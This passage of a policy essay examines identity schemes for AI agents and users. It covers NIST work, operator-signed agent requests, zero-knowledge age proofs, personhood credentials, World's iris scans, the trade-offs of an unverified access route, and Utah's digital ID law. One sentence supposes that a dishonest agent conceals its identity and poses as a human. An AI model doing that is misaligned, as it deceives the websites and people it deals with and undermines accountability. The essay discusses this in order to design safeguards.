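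NIST has been clearer about the direction it favours. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* argued that agents need their own credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. Many people now simply give an agent their password, so a website cannot tell whether the person or the agent is acting. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having separate identities. NIST thinks consumers' agents are the harder problem, because businesses have little control over them. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as early. NIST published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, in October (Booth, 2026).

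Some companies want each agent strongly linked to its principal. Persona (2026), which checks passports for Anthropic, told NIST that every action by an agent should be traceable to the "verified human or organization" that authorised it. Persona sells that verification, so it would benefit from such a rule. Two industry coalitions also asked NIST for identity binding that auditors could review when agents buy and sell (Kotz, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). In August an American intelligence official, Doug Cossa, called for digital IDs for agents and said the government had no unified system for identifying them across its agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

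Businesses have begun identifying agents without waiting for NIST. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, is essentially an operator ID. The operator publishes a cryptographic key, and its agent signs each request to a website, which can then check the signature. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on the same method and can also pass on details that help a shop recognise the customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires agents to register before they can pay.

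Many other groups are working on parts of the problem. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector*, says those trying to make agents more trustworthy include FIDO and GLEIF, a foundation that oversees identification codes for companies. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less duplication between two of the main internet standards bodies than one might expect. But Otsuka and colleagues found that no single standard covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, thought it too early to know whether any of the proposed systems would work at scale.

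The laws and guidance that Otsuka and colleagues surveyed in April 2026 regulate agent identity only indirectly. The United States had no federal law on AI identity. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but not which agent it is. China requires providers to file public generative AI services with the regulator, which creates an official record of each service but not of each agent. Singapore's cybersecurity agency advises organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents, but each organisation keeps its own.

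### Applying the older objections

The following objections are inferences from what believers and libertarians have said about ID cards, money and computing. The researchers who propose agent IDs acknowledge some of the same dangers.

An agent-only ID gives Priya nothing to accept on her hand, her forehead or her phone, so most Christians who fear a future mark would have little reason to refuse it. The same is true of an ID that names an AI company. But some people saw 666 in grocery barcodes, so a number on a piece of software could still attract suspicion. People who look for forerunners of the mark might also notice that Mastercard already requires software to register before it may pay.

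A principal-linked ID is much closer to the mark in Revelation 13, particularly if agents need one to make purchases. Priya would then have to identify herself before her agent could buy anything. For now she can buy the ticket herself, so refusing the ID is less convenient but doesn't prevent her from buying or selling.

That could change if shops came to prefer agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests encouraging agents to use dedicated channels by offering quicker responses and higher request limits than websites built for people. A train company could go further by reserving its cheapest fares for identified agents and closing its ticket offices. Nobody would force Priya to get an ID, but travelling without one would cost her more. Critics of digital ID predict that voluntary schemes will become compulsory in a similar way.

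Chan and colleagues' own recommendations are more cautious. They want limited experiments, and think services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with restrictions on how much those agents can do. They see the best case for requiring IDs in large financial transactions and in services that let an agent contact people. By that standard, a train company would have no good reason to require an ID from an agent buying a single ticket.

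Privacy campaigners would have different grounds for objecting to each type of agent ID. Agent-only IDs can link records, and operator IDs make the operator's customer database more useful to the police. Chan and colleagues accept that an overreaching government could force operators to reveal their users. They also expect pressure to attach more information to IDs once they exist, a form of function creep. An operator that already knows its customers might need to add little more than a field to turn an operator ID into a principal-linked one.

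*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and people with unusual ideas. Someone using an agent to send documents to a newspaper has far more to lose from being identified than someone using one to buy a train ticket, so a single rule for all agents would be hard to justify.

If Priya ever needed a principal-linked ID to shop, bank and travel, losing it could resemble having her bank account frozen, as happened to some people in Canada. She could pay cash at a station only if it still had staff to accept it.

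The argument about permission depends more on who imposes the requirement than on what the ID reveals. Many libertarians would let a train company refuse unidentified agents, just as they would let it refuse cash. The argument would apply to a law requiring people to register an agent before running it, even if the register contained no names, because people would need the state's permission to use their own software. In Montana, such a law might have to pass the strict test in the Right to Compute Act.

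### Marking machines instead of people

Agent IDs could also protect people from identity checks. Websites already ask visitors to prove they are human by clicking on pictures of traffic lights. If agents identified themselves, websites might be able to stop testing everyone else. Chan and colleagues suggest letting agents skip these tests in exchange for showing an ID. A privacy campaigner could reasonably prefer this to making people show a passport to prove they aren't machines.

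A dishonest agent can decline to identify itself and pretend to be a person. Websites therefore still have to work out which unmarked visitors are human, and picture tests are becoming useless for this as AI improves.

Marking AI agents as machines can work well enough where a few disguised agents do little harm. The train company could limit how many seats an unidentified visitor may reserve in an hour. Priya would never reach the limit, while a ticket tout's agent would have to identify itself or buy slowly. This approach works less well in an online vote, where one person could send thousands of agents that each cast a single vote. The organiser would probably need proof that each voter is a different human.

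World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, sells a version of that proof. It scans people's irises and gives them an anonymous credential showing that each is a unique human, which their agents can also carry. A train company could learn that a real person was behind Priya's agent without learning her name. That would answer part of the privacy objection, but not the objection of believers such as the Russian campaigner Valery Filimonov, who oppose biometrics themselves and see harm in the scan whatever the credential reveals.

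## Designs that answer the objections, and what they cost

World's credential hides its owner's name, but getting one requires an eye scan. Other designs have similar trade-offs. Some answer the privacy objection but not the religious one, and others protect honest users but let a few dishonest ones through.

### Identifying only companies

A rule can identify companies and other legal entities without identifying any individuals. A compute registry, for example, could record that a company with a certain registration number owns 50,000 chips at a certain address. Nobody would have to show a passport, so someone who fears that digital ID is the mark of the beast would have almost nothing to refuse.

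The main weakness is that people can hide behind companies. Forming a shell company is cheap in many places, and a government that wants to know who controls one has to ask who owns it, which puts individuals back in the record. The design also misses a programmer who rents chips in her own name, which matters if the rule's threshold is low enough for individuals to reach. The design is almost useless for checks on chatbot users, because most of them are individuals.

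### Proving an age without a name

Suppose Leah, born on 14 March 1998, wants to use a chatbot for adults only. She has already shown her documents to an issuer, such as a state licensing office, and keeps a digital credential on her phone. Selective disclosure lets her show one fact from the credential and keep the rest hidden. It commonly works like this:

1. The issuer lists each fact separately, including her name, her address, her birth date and "over 18: yes".
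2. It adds a long random number to each fact and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the text.
3. It signs the list of fingerprints and sends it to Leah's phone with the facts and the random numbers.
4. Her phone gives the chatbot company the signed list, the fact "over 18: yes" and the random number for that fact.
5. The company calculates the fact's fingerprint, finds it on the list and checks the issuer's signature.

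Without the random numbers, the company could fingerprint each of the roughly 36,500 possible birth dates in a century and see which one was on Leah's list. Her phone also uses a secret key to sign a fresh message from the company, so a thief can't reuse a copied proof.

However, the signed list is the same every time, so it works like a serial number. Two companies that compared their records could tell that the same person had visited both. Leah's phone could carry 50 versions of the credential and use each one once, but the issuer would still recognise its own signatures if a company showed them to it.

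A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It avoids this problem because the phone never sends the signature. The simplest kind proves that Leah's phone holds a secret number *x*. Everyone can see *y* = *g*ˣ, but the calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which working back from *y* to *x* would take impractically long.

The phone picks a random number *k* and sends *t* = *g*ᵏ. The company replies with a random number *c*, and the phone answers with *s* = *k* + *cx*. The company checks that *g*ˢ equals *t* × *y*ᶜ. Someone who doesn't know *x* cannot reliably answer, because they have to commit to *t* before they see *c*. The company cannot work out *x* from the answer, because it doesn't know *k*. The phone must pick a new *k* each time, since anyone who saw two answers with the same *k* could subtract one from the other and find *x*.

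An age proof builds on the same idea. On 5 December 2026 the company asks Leah's phone to prove that she was born on or before 5 December 2008. The phone calculates that she was born 3,919 days before the cut-off. It then proves that it holds the issuer's signature on a birth date, and that the gap from that date to the cut-off is not negative, without revealing the signature, the date or the gap.

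To do so, it shows that the gap is a number with 16 binary digits, each 0 or 1, without revealing the digits. Sixteen digits cover every gap from 0 to 65,535 days, or about 179 years. A 17-year-old's gap would be negative, and no combination of binary digits adds up to a negative number. The company learns only whether the proof is valid and who issued the credential.

### How the link comes back

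The issuer knows who Leah is because it checked her documents, but it doesn't know where she uses her credential unless someone tells it. The usual reason for a chatbot company to contact the issuer is to check whether the credential has been cancelled. If the company does this at each visit, the issuer gets a record of where Leah goes. Companies can download a list of cancellations instead, but the list will always be slightly out of date, so a thief may be able to use the credential on a stolen phone for a few more hours.

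Leah can also be identified from information other than the proof of age. Her phone sends its internet address along with the proof, and she may have paid for the chatbot by card. If her account is already in her name, even a perfect proof won't hide who she is.

Repeated use creates further leaks. A company that checks a teenager's age every day learns his birth date on the first day he passes. *Part 3* of the State of Utah's *Utah SEDI Implementation Guide* (2026), a non-binding working draft on the state's new digital ID, warns that rare combinations of facts, or the timing of proofs, can connect visits that share no identifier. For example, a proof that someone is over 90 and lives in a particular village may describe only one person. The guide adds that automated tests cannot detect every such link.

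Privacy also makes cheating harder to notice. If nobody can link Leah's proofs, she could supply them to a thousand teenagers without any website detecting a pattern. The issuer can make such sharing harder by tying the credential to her phone's security chip and her face, but that shuts out people with old phones.

An anonymous age proof doesn't help investigators identify the user. This is fine for a rule that protects children, but it defeats a rule meant to trace whoever used a model in a cyberattack. A designer could add an encrypted name that only a court may open, but someone would have to hold the key, and Leah would again have to trust that person.

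### One credential per human

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. Websites can check that a visitor holds one, but cannot link that visitor's activity across sites, even if they cooperate with the issuer.

A phone can make a pseudonym for each website by hashing a secret number together with the site's name. The user keeps the same pseudonym on every visit to one site and has a different, unrelated one on each other site. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the pseudonym comes from a secret on the issuer's list, without revealing which one. The organiser of an online vote could count each pseudonym once, and an AI company could ban an abusive user without learning their name.

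The ban is also a drawback, because someone the company banned by mistake could not just open another account. The issuer also has to make sure nobody enrols twice, which takes either official records or a measurement of the body. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single one decides who counts as a person. But one person can collect five credentials from five issuers unless the issuers compare their lists, and comparing them creates something close to a central register.

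World has tried this on a large scale. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's irises and turns the images into a code, which World checks against the codes of everyone who has already enrolled. World says it deletes the photographs by default and splits each code among several organisations so that none can read it alone.

Millions of people have enrolled in World, but many regulators have restricted it. Kenya suspended the project in August 2023, within two weeks of its launch, after crowds had queued in Nairobi for cryptocurrency worth about $50. In May 2025 the country's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, partly because it had used the payments to obtain consent. Spain's data protection agency halted the scans in March 2024 after complaints, including some that World had scanned minors. Two months later, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered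 World to stop, finding that it collected more data than it needed. Brazil banned payments for scans in January 2025.

These authorities mostly objected to what happened at enrolment. The cryptography applies later, when someone uses the credential, so it could not resolve their objections. The payments also make World's popularity hard to interpret, since people who queued for $50 may have had no interest in proving they were human.

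### Leaving a route open without checks

An AI company could verify the identity of users who agree and still serve those who refuse. This would help believers, privacy campaigners and people without papers, but it would also attract people with something to hide.

As an invented example, suppose a company has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 intend to misuse its model. If 5% of ordinary users and 80% of misusers choose the unverified route, that route has 499,950 ordinary users and 800 misusers, or one misuser in every 626 people. The verified route has 9,499,050 ordinary users and 200 misusers, or one in about 47,500. Misusers are therefore about 76 times as common among unverified users.

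The same answer comes from comparing odds. A misuser's odds of choosing the unverified route are 80 to 20, or 4, and an ordinary user's are 5 to 95, or 1/19. Dividing 4 by 1/19 gives 76. The total number of misusers makes almost no difference to this ratio as long as they are rare. The two percentages matter a great deal:

| Ordinary users who choose the unverified route | Misusers who choose it | Misusers among unverified users | How many times as common as among verified users |
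| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 80% | 1 in 626 | 76 |
| 20% | 80% | 1 in 2,501 | 16 |
| 1% | 80% | 1 in 126 | 393 |
| 5% | 50% | 1 in 1,001 | 19 |
| 5% | 95% | 1 in 527 | 360 |

Even with a ratio of 76, 625 of every 626 unverified users are harmless. Whether the company can reasonably keep the route open depends on how much damage one misuser could do. If each of the 800 sent spam that cost other people $100, the total would be $80,000, or about 16 cents per unverified user. If the model could help someone start an epidemic, even one success among the 800 would be too many, whatever the ratio.

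The unverified route could therefore offer help with letters, translation and most programming, but not working attack code or detailed advice on pathogens. Verified users should not get that code or advice automatically either, because 200 of them are also misusers. If the check exists to protect children, the unverified version has to be suitable for a 13-year-old.

Closing the route would stop fewer than 800 misusers, because some would switch to stolen documents or open-weight models. If 60% switched, the company would stop 320 people, and nearly 500,000 ordinary users would have to verify themselves or leave, about 1,560 for every misuser stopped. That may be worth it to prevent a biological weapon, but it is clearly not worth it to prevent spam.

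If the company makes the unverified route slow and unpleasant, ordinary users will leave, and the share of misusers will rise from 1 in 626 towards 1 in 126. The company could then cite the higher rate as a reason to close the route. Privacy campaigners therefore have a reason to want people with nothing to hide to use the route.

### Limits written into law

Once someone has shown a company her name, cryptography cannot retract it. The State of Utah acknowledges in its draft guide that no known technology stops a recipient from copying readable data, so any limit on sharing has to be a legal one. A law can restrict how a company uses the data and whether it keeps a copy, and can set a deadline for deleting the data or ending the whole scheme.

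How well a law protects personal data depends on its wording. New Hampshire forbids anyone to electronically scan or store personal information from a driving licence without the state's authorisation. Utah's law instead makes a company state its purpose and collect only the data needed for it, but Stanley objects that this purpose can be as broad as marketing or product development. He also points out that digital wallet providers may sell data with the user's express consent, which may take only a quick tap.

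Strict limits also have drawbacks. A company that deletes its records immediately may struggle to show a regulator that it checked anyone or to hear a user's appeal, and an investigator who arrives six months after an attack will find no records.

Laws don't stop hackers either. Colorado shut down its mobile ID app in November 2026 after a hack that may have affected the data of 50,000 to 150,000 people (Quinlan, 2026, *Colorado mobile ID app hacked, app shut down amid investigation*). Unlike limits on how data is used, limits on what data is stored would at least leave hackers with less to take.

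### What cryptography cannot answer

The table rates each design against the five secular arguments and two versions of the mark of the beast objection. The ratings are judgements and apply only if each design works as intended.

| Objection | Only companies | Attribute proof | Personhood credential | Unverified route | Legal limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linked records | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
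| Function creep | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Power to shut people out | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Leaks | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Partly met |
| No permission needed | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| The ID is the mark | Met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| The ID is a forerunner | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |

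An attribute proof is a poor safeguard against function creep because it makes proof easier to ask for. A shop that would never demand a passport might well ask for a proof of age, which looks harmless.

A conditional privacy objector cares about who learns what. If a zero-knowledge proof reveals only that Leah is an adult, and an independent expert has checked the software, that person may have no complaint left. But the proof still shows that Leah holds a valid credential, which is all that matters to a believer who thinks the credential is the mark of the beast. For this believer, better cryptography could even make things worse, because more shops would be willing to require a credential that hardly anyone else objected to.

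When a rule has to cover individuals, the unverified route helps this believer most because they can refuse the credential and still take part. It is only a partial answer because it may not include the tools they need for work. The keypad at Beverly Butcher's mine was a similar option, and it cost his employer nothing.

### Utah's digital ID

Utah, a conservative state where Latter-day Saints have long been the largest religious group, has combined several of these designs in one law. Its chief privacy officer, Christopher Bramwell, traces the state's concern for privacy to the pioneers, who came "to be left alone", according to Biometric Update's *Calling Utah*. Around 2021, a digital identity bill there drew hundreds of protesters.

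The Utah legislature started again with *Individual Digital Identity Amendments* (2025), which set out the principles a state-endorsed digital identity, or SEDI, should respect and ordered a study of how to introduce one. In 2026 both chambers unanimously passed *State-Endorsed Digital Identity Program Amendments* (2026), which replaced the 2025 law, created the programme and took effect on 6 May.

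The State of Utah's *Utah State Endorsed Digital Identity Example Statutory Language* (2026) reproduces the law's main provisions. The law first declares that a person's identity is "innate to the individual's existence and independent of the state", so the state endorses an identity but does not create it. This is a fairly direct reply to people who fear that a government number will replace their name. Residents have a right to a physical ID, and public bodies may not withhold services from people who use one. They also may not reward people for choosing the digital version, which helps to stop the physical option from getting worse.

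The ID must let people prove they are over a certain age without revealing their age or birth date. The ban on state tracking does not cover the information people supplied when they applied, which the state may disclose to anyone with a warrant or court order. The law lets the state keep that information only "as long as necessary", and the draft guide leaves officials to decide the maximum period.

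Every SEDI must also include a unique "personal digital identifier". The holder creates it or has it created, typically as a pair of cryptographic keys, according to the State of Utah's *Part 2*. The draft guide forbids showing the same identifier to different companies, which should reassure most privacy campaigners. This design would not have satisfied Stephen Roy, who refused a number derived from his daughter's own name because the number would be unique to her.

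Supporters included both civil libertarians and conservatives. In the Utah Legislature's *State-Endorsed Digital Identity* (2025), state officials in October 2025 listed the ACLU, the free-market group Libertas, the conservative Eagle Forum and Stand for Health Freedom among the "interested and supportive" groups. That somewhat overstates the ACLU's support, since the ACLU's Stanley praises the law but wants much stronger limits on private companies.

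In an interview with Lennartz (2026) in *Proving Who You Are*, Bramwell explained how the state won people over. Officials held dozens of town halls and changed the bill in response. The night before the committee hearing, Bramwell spent two hours answering questions from Eagle Forum members. At the hearing, he says, their leader announced that she had got what she needed and was ready to support the bill.

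Conservatives also had their own reason to want it. Representative Paul Cutler, the bill's sponsor in the lower house, told Lennartz that the work began with asking how to keep children away from unsuitable online services. The law lets parents hold and manage a child's digital ID.

Utah shows that a religious, conservative state can pass a digital ID law without a revolt, but it is weaker evidence about objections based on the mark of the beast. No church is on the officials' list, and nobody seems to have recorded how many of the earlier protesters had religious motives. Evangelicals, who have written much of the American literature on the mark, are a small minority in the state.

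The plans also give critics of function creep some evidence. The officials' 2025 presentation listed food stamps, voter registration, petitions and bank customer checks among the services that "will rely on" the ID.

Enforcement may disappoint some supporters. Bramwell said at a public discussion in May that people whose data a company misused could "bring action and enforcement", according to TechBuzz News (2026). But the law lets them complain to an ombudsperson, who may refer the case to the attorney general, the only party with express power to sue.

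Nobody has a SEDI yet. In June 2026 TechBuzz News reported that Utah planned small trials in early 2027 and a broader release in late 2027 and 2028. The state has issued a separate mobile driving licence since 2021, but the law behind it expires on 1 January 2027 unless legislators renew it, so residents may have no state digital ID for a while. *Five states join Utah in effort to create digital ID program* (Thomas, 2026) reports that five other states have nevertheless joined Utah's effort. Legislative auditors have until 31 October 2028 to report on whether the state has kept its promise not to track people.
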